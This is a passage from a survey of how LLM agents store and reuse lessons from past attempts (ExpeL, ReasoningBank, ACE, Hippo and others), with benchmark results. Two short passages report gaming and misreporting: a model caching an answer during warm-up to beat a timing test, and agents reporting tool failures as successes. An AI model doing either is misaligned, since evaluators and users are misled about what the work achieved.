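A new insight starts with a score of two. An upvote or an edit adds one point, a downvote removes one, and the program deletes the insight if its score reaches zero. With this scoring, the program can remove bad advice after later comparisons, which is useful because even a successful attempt may contain useless steps.

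In one ALFWorld task, a ReAct agent looked for a pan in drawers and cabinets and ran out of time. ExpeL, which had written an insight about considering an item's nature and typical use, went straight to the stove. A Reflexion agent could have noted where this particular pan was, but ExpeL's insight also applies to other objects in other kitchens.

With GPT-3.5 acting and GPT-4 writing the insights, ExpeL completed 59% of new ALFWorld tasks and answered 39% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 40% and 28% for ReAct. Reflexion reached 54% on ALFWorld and 40% on HotpotQA after three retries on the test tasks themselves. ExpeL needed no retries on the test tasks, but it had already made many attempts at the training tasks, and it needs feedback on whether those attempts succeeded.

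With insights alone, the agent scored higher than with stored examples alone on question answering (36% versus 31% on HotpotQA), but lower on household tasks (50% versus 55% on ALFWorld). The choice of examples also mattered, since replacing similar successes with random ones lowered the ALFWorld score from 59% to 42.5%.

When Zhao and colleagues also gave the insight writer the agent's reflections, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%. They suspect some reflections were hallucinated. A reflection can misdescribe a failure, as in the example of the mug and the desk lamp, whereas a pair of trajectories shows what the agent did differently when it succeeded.

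ExpeL's insights from HotpotQA also helped on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after GPT-4 adapted the insights to FEVER, but the gain was only two points when GPT-4 saw no FEVER examples while adapting them. The agent uses the same Wikipedia search tool on both datasets, so this is transfer between closely related tasks.

### What ReasoningBank stores

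Unlike ExpeL, which stops learning when practice ends, ReasoningBank learns from every task it attempts. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with two earlier kinds of memory, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM). Synapse stores successful trajectories and shows them to the agent as examples, while AWM extracts the routines that successful trajectories have in common.

A ReasoningBank entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice, called its content. The agent handles each task as follows:

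1. The program compares embeddings to find the past task whose request is most similar to the new one.
2. The program adds the titles and contents of that task's entries to the prompt. At each step, the agent has to say whether it will use each entry before it acts.
3. After the attempt, the same language model acts as a judge and labels the trajectory a success or a failure.
4. The model then writes up to three new entries. After a success, the prompt asks why the attempt worked. After a failure, it asks what went wrong and how to prevent it. Both prompts ask for lessons that aren't tied to a particular website or request.
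5. The program appends the new entries to the memory, without merging or deleting any.

By default, the agent retrieves the entries from only one past task. On 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 49.7% with one past task, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Advice from less similar tasks may conflict with the best advice or distract from it.

### A lesson from a failed shopping task

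Suppose a user asks for the price of the cheapest electric kettle in an online shop. The agent searches for "kettle", reads the first page of results and answers $34. The shop lists its products by popularity, and there is a $22 kettle on page three. The judge doesn't know the right price, but it can see that the agent never sorted the results, so it labels the attempt a failure. The model then writes this entry:

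```
Title:        Sort before naming an extreme
Description:  Rank the full list when a task asks for the cheapest,
              newest or best item.
Content:      The first page may show only some of the results, in an
              order unrelated to the question. Sort by the property the
              task asks about, or check every page, before answering.
```

A week later, another user asks for the highest-rated desk fan. The kettle request is the most similar one in memory, so the program retrieves its entry, and the agent sorts the fans by rating before answering. The lesson applies to this request because it doesn't mention kettles and isn't limited to prices.

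Retrieval limits which new tasks such a lesson can help with. The same advice would help an agent find the oldest unanswered complaint in a customer-service system. But the program chooses entries by comparing requests, and this request looks nothing like the one about the kettle. If the memory contains any other task about complaints, the program will probably retrieve that task's entries instead, even if they have nothing to do with sorting.

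### Results on websites and software

Ouyang and colleagues tested the memories on 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
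| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank also helped on SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent must fix 500 reported problems in existing software. The share the agent fixed rose from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Synapse helped slightly with Flash and not at all with Pro.

With Flash on WebArena, the agent with memory used only about 4% more tokens in total than the agent without it. Judging attempts and writing entries took extra tokens, but the agent needed 8.3 steps per task instead of 9.7, which offset much of the increase.

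These results show that lessons can help with new tasks on familiar websites, but the evidence for wider transfer is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues point to the 29 WebArena tasks that involve several websites, where ReasoningBank beat the other memory methods. But it solved only four of them with each Gemini model and one with Claude. Without memory, the Gemini models solved three and two, and Claude solved none. On unfamiliar kinds of website in Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, Flash chose the right page element 40.6% of the time with ReasoningBank, up from 35.8%, but it completed only 1.6% of the tasks without an error, up from 1.0%.

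### Why failures help one memory and harm another

In the main WebArena comparison, Synapse and AWM learned only from successes. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding failed attempts to each method's memory, running Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks.

| Memory | Successes only, % | Successes and failures, % |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

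The results probably differ because each memory uses failed trajectories differently. AWM extracts a routine to repeat. From the failed kettle search, it might extract "search for the product, open the results, report the lowest price shown", which would lead to the same mistake again. ReasoningBank instead prompts for a way to avoid the mistake, so the same trajectory produces a warning. However, ReasoningBank gained only six tasks and AWM lost only four, so these differences could be due to chance.

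*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) supports the explanation with a separate experiment showing that models tend to copy the attempts they see. Before a model had seen a set of stored attempts, 16.3% of its outputs happened to match one of them. When the attempts were added to the prompt without their scores, 34.3% did. The model reproduced the worst attempt 3.1% of the time, up from 0.7%, but the best attempt only 1.8% of the time, up from 1.1%. An agent that stores failures therefore needs to turn them into advice, or at least make clear that they failed.

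### Learning from several attempts at one task

Comparing several attempts at the same task makes it easier to identify the decision that caused a failure. If an agent succeeds in the three attempts where it sorts the results and fails in the two where it doesn't, the lesson is probably to sort them. ExpeL makes the same kind of comparison by pairing failed attempts with successful ones.

Ouyang and colleagues built this idea into memory-aware test-time scaling (MaTTS). Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a task when the agent is already in use. In the parallel version, the agent makes several attempts using its memory. The model then reads all the trajectories together and writes up to five entries about what separated the good attempts from the bad. In the sequential version, the agent rechecks and revises one attempt several times, and its notes from these checks also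 go into the lessons.

The table gives the results of the parallel version on the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

| | One attempt | Random attempt out of five | Model's choice out of five | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.0 | – | 42.2 | 52.4 |
| ReasoningBank with MaTTS | 49.7 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 62.1 |

The success rate rose from 49.7% to 55.1%. Better memory accounts for 3.3 points of that gain, since a random attempt out of the five succeeded 53.0% of the time. The other 2.1 points came from having the model choose which attempt to submit. When the model wrote lessons from each of the five attempts separately, its chosen attempt succeeded 52.4% of the time, so writing lessons by comparing the attempts added 2.7 points, or about five tasks. The sequential version reached 54.5% with five rounds of checking.

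The last column shows how much a better evaluator could raise scores. The agent without memory solved 52.4% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, more than ReasoningBank solved with one attempt. But the model often failed to pick the successful attempt, so this agent scored only 42.2%. Retrying may therefore compete with a good memory if a program can reliably check each attempt, but memory has a clearer advantage otherwise.

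Later methods add safeguards. If every attempt fails, the extraction prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) lets the model write only a warning or something to check, because it has no evidence that any alternative works. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) compares four attempts by an agent with past experience and four by one without, to help show whether the experience helped on that task.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

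ReasoningBank's original tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Most of what such lessons contain may be redundant for a stronger model, or a stronger model may write and apply them better. Many newer studies can't show whether stronger models benefit more or less from these lessons, because they also use modest models. For example, *LifeMem* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2-exp and Qwen3-32B.

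*Learning on the Job* (2025) introduced MUSE, an agent for office work that has the same limitation but provides a useful test of transfer. MUSE stores general advice about difficult situations, step-by-step procedures for parts of tasks, and tips for each tool. After each part of a task, a second agent uses the same tools to check the work, and it writes the memory. If the working agent fails at a part, it may ignore the stored procedures when it retries, which lets it explore other approaches.

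In *Towards Self-Evolving Agents*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the agent MUSE practise three times on 18 tasks in a simulated company, then froze its memory and tested it on 12 hard tasks it hadn't seen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, MUSE averaged 33.4% with the memory and 23.7% without it, including credit for partly finished work. It reached 24 of 59 checkpoints instead of 18. MUSE also set a record of 51.8% on the full set of 175 tasks, but the agents it was compared with used other models, so the record doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

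*Mem²Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the stronger GPT-5-chat and found that lessons still helped, though less than the ability to make tools. Its agent writes both lessons and new tools, and averaged 70.2% across eight benchmarks. The average fell by 4.7 points without the lessons about carrying out tasks, by 3.1 without those about building tools, and by 10.3 when the agent could not create tools. The lessons also raised the share of new tools that worked the first time from 53% to 72% on the three benchmarks that needed the most new tools.

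*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on frontier models. Seven models worked on long AI research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. Each model wrote lessons from its best attempt at one task, then used them on other tasks of the same general kind. There were 19 such tasks, with three attempts at each with the lessons and three without. The table shows the change in score for five of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

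| Model | Change in average score | Change in best of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |

Without lessons, Opus 4.7 was the strongest model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the weakest. Adding lessons helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro the most and Opus 4.7 hardly at all on average. But GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which had the next-highest average scores overall, still improved clearly, so strong models can also benefit from lessons.

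The content of the lessons explains some of the differences. DeepSeek's lessons were to check the task's constraints, verify its work and undo harmful changes. It scored zero in 13 of 57 attempts without these lessons and in none with them. Opus had learned to cache results, which saves time when inputs repeat. It spent six rounds applying this to a task whose inputs mostly didn't repeat, and the caching only slowed the program down.

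Gemini's lessons included a way to cheat. On a task that required speeding up a calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result when the timer was running. This raised its best score on that task by 0.62 without making the calculation faster. If all 19 tasks count equally, that gain added about 0.03 to Gemini's overall best-of-three score, which would otherwise have fallen.

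The same study suggests that lessons don't always transfer between models. GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 both improved with lessons they had written themselves, but GLM lost its gains when it used LongCat's lessons, and LongCat didn't benefit from GLM's. Transfer looks more promising in MUSE, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 36.8% on the practice tasks with the stored memory and 28.0% without it. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that all three models they tested did better with written lessons than with access to all the files from the earlier task.

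Short lessons can do badly when very different kinds of tasks arrive in a mixed order. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted ReasoningBank on such a stream of 398 tasks, including poker hands, sales forecasts and banking requests, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A system that could choose a different kind of memory for each group of tasks beat ReasoningBank by 0.189 to 0.358 points, on a scale where 1 is close to a perfect score.

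Opus 4.7 scored 0.243 with this system and 0.060 without memory. The system beat ReasoningBank by at least 0.189 with every model, so Opus 4.7 could have scored at most about 0.05 with ReasoningBank, no better than without memory. This is an estimate because the ReasoningBank averages come from three runs and the others from five.

Many of these tasks depend on details that a general strategy leaves out, such as how the tables in a database fit together or how fast sales are growing. The system had five options, including ReasoningBank, and could keep whole trajectories for one group of tasks and a statistical model for another. Some tasks may offer little that can be learned in words. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra recognised images from partial views with 31% accuracy without lasting memory and 32% with it. When it was also told whether its answers were correct, accuracy was 28%.

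## Keeping a growing memory accurate and usable

Lessons that help an agent at first can harm its performance as more of them accumulate. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a long sequence of programming tasks and regularly tested its memory on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. Two memory methods, ReasoningBank and AWM, helped early on, but the agent later did worse with either one than with no memory, even on the first 50 tasks. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and AWM held 270.

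Part of the problem may be retrieval. New entries compete with older ones for a place in the prompt, so a useful lesson can be stored but never reach the agent. Hippo, a memory system by Song and colleagues, lets the agent choose among the closest matches, but it still selected a suitable entry in only 75.2% of the WebArena cases that had one. Entries can also contradict each other or, like the note about Redis, go out of date. Having a language model regularly tidy the whole memory could help, but it can also destroy information.

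### How rewriting damages a memory

Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed what they call context collapse in one AppWorld run with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its entire memory at every update. By step 60, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no memory.

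Such a sudden loss may be rare, but rewriting can also damage a memory gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its memory after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When each update drew on all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

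Choosing puzzles that the model had just solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were probably lucky. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs avoids most of this problem. In the repeat, the average success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten rounds.

The model often grouped together puzzles that needed different methods, or wrote lessons without saying when they applied. In ALFWorld, for example, lessons about moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Each later update then built on these mistakes.

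Stronger models also decline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the ability to delete entries. With GPT-5.5, the agent's accuracy on the puzzles was 78% without memory, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 28%, 40% and 18%. A peak is the best of several tests, so some decline from it is likely by chance, but both models ended 10 points below their scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but finished 8 points above its starting level.

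### ACE's separate entries

ACE avoids full rewrites by storing each lesson as a numbered entry with two counters. An entry might look like this:

```
[music-00017]  helpful=6  harmful=1
Read every page of a playlist before counting its songs.
```

The same language model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and works out what to learn from it, refining its analysis up to five times.
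3. The curator turns these lessons into a few short new entries.

Ordinary code then adds the new entries and updates the counters, so the language model cannot compress the whole memory. The code also compares embeddings to find and remove duplicate entries.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% with the correct answers and to 57.2% without them. The starting score is lower than the 63.7% in the collapse example because this average includes harder tasks and a stricter measure. Most of the gain didn't depend on the reflector, since ACE still scored 55.1% without it and with only one pass through the training tasks.

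ACE also beat Dynamic Cheatsheet when both learned during the test, by 59.5% to 51.9%, but ACE had already learned from the training tasks. Without that earlier step, ACE scored 56.1%.

Small edits take much less time than full rewrites. On the financial benchmark FiNER, ACE took about 1.5 hours to learn during the test and cost $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and cost $17.70. On AppWorld, ACE needed 357 practice attempts and 2.6 hours, while GEPA, a method that searches for a good short prompt, needed 1,434 attempts and 15 hours.

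ACE's longer prompts add to the cost of every later task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut ACE's input cost by 82.6%, but short prompts can get the discount too.

### When ACE's counters mislead

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with three open-weight models on AppWorld, WebShop and ALFWorld. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark run with both systems, the average score was 53.8 without memory, 51.6 with ACE and 61.3 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole memory, did better even though only ACE received feedback on whether its attempts had succeeded.

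Most of this result comes from one case, Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld, where ACE lowered the score from 78.4 to 19.2. Without this case, the averages are 50.3 with no memory, 56.3 with ACE and 58.2 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

On AppWorld, ACE wrote a rule that the agent must always give an answer in words when it finishes a task, but many of the tasks require only an action and no answer. With this and similar rules in its prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. Yet ACE had counted the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The reflector's input showed only whether each attempt passed, so it couldn't identify the answer as the problem. When the input showed which tests had failed, the reflector didn't write such a rule.

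The counters did little better in general. When Pham and colleagues measured the actual effect of 81 groups of lessons, it had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the number of helpful marks. Luck also mattered. In another AppWorld test with the same model, they built the memory three times from the same tasks in different orders. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three memories and 78.4 without a memory.

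### The case for short prompts

GEPA is based on the view that a few well-chosen instructions are better than a long list. It runs the agent on practice tasks, has a language model explain the errors, and tests revised prompts. It keeps several of the best prompts as starting points for further changes, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that GEPA has outperformed reinforcement learning with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts.

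"Agentic Context Engineering" (ACE) argues that repeated optimization tends to produce short, generic advice. In one earlier study, prompts for writing software tests converged on nearly identical instructions to check that the code behaves as expected. An agent that operates apps needs details, such as how a particular app divides its results into pages. On AppWorld, GEPA scored 46.4%, 13 points below ACE, when both had the same access to correct answers.

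Zhang, Hu and colleagues agree that some tasks need only a short prompt. HotpotQA questions often benefit more from a short prompt on how to find and combine evidence than from a long one. One reusable rule may be enough for the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24.

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of lessons matters more than their length. When they cut ACE's memories at random to 40% of their size, the average score hardly changed (50.9, against 51.2 for the full memories). Keeping the lessons most often marked helpful did no better.

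Their own method, Randomized Block Curation, finds out what the lessons do. It sorts them into eight groups by topic and, on each practice task, includes each group with probability one half. The estimated effect of a group is then

average success with the group − average success without it.

The groups of lessons appear at random, so the effects of other lessons and of task difficulty average out. The method keeps the groups with positive effects. It does this for three memories built from the same tasks. It then compares the shortened memories, the full memories and no memory on further practice tasks, and uses whichever performs best.

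Across both systems, this raised the average score to 66.9, from 55.5 with full memories. Just choosing the best full memory, or none, gave 66.4, so most of the benefit came from that final comparison. Selecting lessons helped more when ACE had been learning for longer. In one AppWorld test, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 without memory, 46.6 with the full memory, and 84.9 with the selected lessons, which made up 31% of the text.

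### Adding and deleting entries

Hippo combines new lessons with old ones without editing existing text. It learns from a task as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at the task with the same memory.
2. A judge looks for attempts that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons, and the model writes a reflection on each. If all eight attempts were sound, the memory stays as it is.
3. The model compares the attempts and writes a lesson that includes when to apply it.
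4. The model compares this lesson with similar entries. It discards the lesson if it is a duplicate. If the lesson overlaps or conflicts with an old entry, the model adds a new entry with clearer conditions and deletes the old one.

In one WebArena task, the agent had to create a project on a code-hosting site and add two members, and it succeeded in one of eight attempts. A link for inviting team members looked like the right control but could lead to a help page. Hippo's lesson described this problem and included instructions to use the members page and check that every name appeared there. With the lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks, compared with none without memory. The tasks were nearly the same, so applying the lesson required little generalization.

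Step 2 also guards against lucky successes. Some WebArena tasks have "N/A" as the correct answer, and an agent can give that answer just because its search failed. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with simple success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

Song and colleagues compared different ways of updating a memory, as did Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The table gives success rates in percent. Hippo's figures come from WebArena with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others from ARC-AGI puzzles with GPT-5.4.

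| Update rule | Hippo, WebArena | ARC-AGI puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 54.6 | 43.2 |
| Only add entries | 70.1 | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| Keep the original attempts | – | 76.6 |

In both studies, rewriting did worst, and deleting entries was better than only adding them. On WebArena, rewriting lowered the agent's score below the 64.2% it achieved without memory. On the puzzles, the add-only version's score rose from 50.0% to 70.0% when the model couldn't see its old entries while writing new ones. Earlier mistakes apparently influence new lessons even when nobody edits the old entries.

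After 400 tasks in the long programming sequence, Hippo held only 83 entries. With it, the agent solved 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 points more than with ReasoningBank or AWM. A version that only added entries scored 14 and 16 points lower than the full Hippo. Each test set has only 50 tasks, and all the methods followed a single task order.

Hippo's eight attempts per task take a lot of compute, and Song and colleagues themselves argue that such methods should be compared with plain retries. On four WebArena sites, Hippo's average success rate per attempt was 71.8%, up from 64.3% without memory. An agent without memory succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 73.6% of the tasks. As with ReasoningBank, retrying may therefore work as well as using memory if a program can recognize a correct result.

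Microsoft's *EvoLib* merges more readily, combining each new lesson with similar ones into a more general lesson. It weights each entry by how much it helps with the current task and how much it contributes to useful lessons later, so an entry can remain important because better ones grew out of it. Microsoft reports that EvoLib beat other memory systems on mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, and that its results were stable when the task order changed. However, other systems lost important conditions when they merged lessons into more general ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that each of the seven memory systems they tested declined from its peak in at least one setting, but they didn't test EvoLib.

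### Testing a lesson before storing it

A program can also try to keep bad lessons out of memory, since a single one can do lasting harm. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in its notes that it had to throw towers into position, when it could place them. After researchers erased this note, the agent built significantly taller towers.

Anchor, introduced by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, tests each lesson on the decision that prompted it. The model picks up to five important decisions from an attempt, labels each as good or bad, and writes a lesson about it. The program then returns to each decision and reads off the model's probabilities for the available actions, first without the lesson (P) and then with it (P'). With P̄ as the average of the two, the size of the change is

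M = ½ Σ P log₂(P/P̄) + ½ Σ P' log₂(P'/P̄),

where the sums run over the actions. M is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common.

Anchor stores a lesson from a good decision if M is at least 0.05 and the lesson makes the original action both more likely and the top choice. For a bad decision, M must be at least 0.12, and the lesson must make the original action clearly less likely or rank below another action. Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues examined in ALFWorld hardly changed the probabilities.

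With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent completed 61.2% of new ALFWorld tasks without memory and 73.4% when it stored every lesson. Filtering lessons by the size of the change alone raised this to 74.9%. Adding the test of direction raised it to 96.3%, with 41% fewer entries than storing everything. The best competing memory system reached 92.5%, so Anchor beat it by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 22.9 points over its own unfiltered version.

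In ALFWorld, Anchor scores only the first token of each action, usually the verb. It can't distinguish going to desk 1 from going to desk 2, so it might reject a lesson like the one about the desk lamp. Anchor also needs a list of possible actions and the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

The test covers only the original decision, and a lesson that improves that decision may still make others worse. *When Should Agents Remember?* compared storing every lesson, storing those that improved the original task, and storing a set that later proved safe. Selecting lessons that improved the original task wasn't enough to keep the memory reliable over time. Some harmful lessons became useful after their scope was narrowed.

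### Facts that go out of date

A correct lesson can become wrong when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on small simulated services after a tool changed without notice. Agents that had used the tool successfully before the change stopped checking its results and reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. The experiment used a very simple agent, and an agent with its own verification step might notice the change.

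An outdated fact left in memory can mislead a model even when the current fact is also present. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models questions with four statements each, one of which contained the answer. Both models always answered correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where this made a right answer wrong, the model gave the outdated fact. The gap between the two suggests that stronger models handle such conflicts better, but both are modest by current standards.

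Dates help a system put the newest entry first, but the agent may still read the older ones below it. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memories that returned the same top entry for every question. When the prompt didn't show dates, answer accuracy still differed by 29.5 points in one test and 65.6 in another. Deleting the older entry solves this if the system recognizes that both entries are about the same fact and receives them in the right order.

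### Raw logs or summaries

Summarizing loses information, so an agent might do better with the original records of its attempts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared prompts containing full records with prompts containing condensed lessons. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Full records | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
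| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

Full records did best in five of the six rows, with large margins on ALFWorld. ALFWorld's household tasks closely resemble one another, so an agent can often follow an old record almost step by step. The margins were smaller on AppWorld, where ACE was the best method with Claude Haiku 4.5. ACE also beat full records with Qwen3.5-27B, 76% to 73%, when it could learn from the correct answers.

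A model that could keep its ARC-AGI attempts, delete them or condense them into lessons mostly kept them. It performed better this way than when it was forced to write lessons after every update, and disabling lessons entirely did not hurt its performance.

These experiments support keeping the records, but they don't test whether a strong model can search a large archive. The records were already in the prompt, whereas an agent with thousands of past attempts would have to find the right ones first. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some kind of summary, and recommend keeping the original evidence and writing lessons only occasionally. Raw material was less useful than lessons in the research and engineering tasks that Li, Yang and colleagues studied.

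## Moving lessons from memory into the model's weights

Full records and short lessons both take up room in the prompt, and they help only if the agent receives the right ones and acts on them. Some researchers therefore train the model on stored experience, so that the agent behaves differently even with no lesson in its prompt. The experiments described here trained models with 4 to 13 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

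### What training can add and what it costs

*Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly full records can fill a small model's context window. On database tasks, Qwen2.5-7B could work with 16 records of past successes in its prompt but not with 32. The paper's method compresses some records into 20 trained prompt tokens, which are lists of numbers instead of words, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This made room for more experience but hardly affected accuracy when the records already fit. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate on database tasks was 65.2% without the compression and 65.1% with it.

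Training may also help when a model can't use written advice. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that a small model did worse with a larger model's lessons in its prompt, but improved when it was trained on them. Practice can sometimes give a model an ability that instructions can't. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list ALFWorld results for Qwen2.5-7B in *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization*: 42.7% with Reflexion, 46.3% with ExpeL and 77.6% after training with GRPO. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that runs several attempts at a task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. It also gives the model far more practice than Reflexion does, so the comparison is uneven.

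However, training takes a lot of computation and requires access to the weights. It can also make the model forget earlier abilities or change behavior unrelated to the lesson, including how safely the agent acts. And a developer can't delete a lesson from the weights the way they could delete the note about Redis. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about users into a model and found that the model forgot the facts as they aged and couldn't tell when a fact had never been recorded. It therefore keeps a text memory as well and checks the model's answers against it.

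### Training with the lesson removed

Most of these methods share one procedure:

1. The agent attempts a task with a reflection or skill in its prompt, often after failing without one.
2. An evaluator checks the attempt, and the program keeps it only if it succeeded.
3. The program deletes the reflection or skill from the saved record.
4. Training makes the model more likely to take the same actions when it sees only the task.

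If x is the task and m is the lesson, the agent produces the trajectory τ with probability π(τ | x, m). Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = −Σ log π(τ | x),

where the sum runs over the successful attempts. Suppose the shopping agent finds the cheapest kettle after reading the advice to sort before naming an extreme. The training example contains the user's request and the sorting steps, but not the advice. After many such examples, the model should sort without a reminder.

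An early version was *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The agent made three attempts at each training task, and a second model, the reflector, used feedback from the environment to correct the failed attempts. The agent then trained on its own successes and the successful corrections. On ALFWorld, Llama-2-7B completed 8.9% of new tasks before training, 37.3% after training on its own successes, and about 51% with the corrections added. On HotpotQA, the corrections raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy by only two points, from 27.6% to 29.6%. The trained agent works without the reflector, so unlike Reflexion, it needs no feedback on the test tasks.

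*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the procedure with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, reflects and tries again, and all three steps contribute to training. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning halved the number of runs per attempt so that both methods used about the same computation. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, the models had to work out the rules. Qwen3-4B's average reward was 0.06 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.87 with reflection. Olmo-3-7B improved less, with 0.04 and 0.20, and the gains on HotpotQA were at most 11 points. Reflection probably helps most when the model would rarely succeed by trial and error, because ordinary reinforcement learning then has few successes to learn from.

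The shared procedure still fails if the agent never succeeds even when given a lesson. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the model on its own explanations of its attempts, successful or not. The model learns to predict the words of each explanation but not the actions it took. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of problems fixed in SWE-Bench Verified from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. The two methods differ by only six problems out of 500, but the new one also trained faster.

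They also trained the model on single tasks it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. Its success rate reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. This is weak evidence that the model learned to solve something it couldn't solve before. A model that succeeds 1.75% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing 64 times in a row, so it may have had that success rate from the start.

### Agent-Reflex: learning to recover from errors

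Agents' tools often time out or return errors. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to recover from these failures. They built 557 simulated services, each with a database and tools, and made the tools fail in ways copied from real error messages. Nine models of very different sizes attempted the tasks. A language model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery skills.

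Qwen3-8B used these skills to produce three kinds of training example. In the first, it resumed a failed attempt from the first mistake, with a relevant skill in its prompt. In the second, it restarted the whole task with the skill. In the third, a simulated user turned the skill into a correction given during the task. The program kept only successful attempts and removed the skills, but left the user's corrections in place because real users can supply them. The model then went through a round of reinforcement learning, during which some of the tools still failed.

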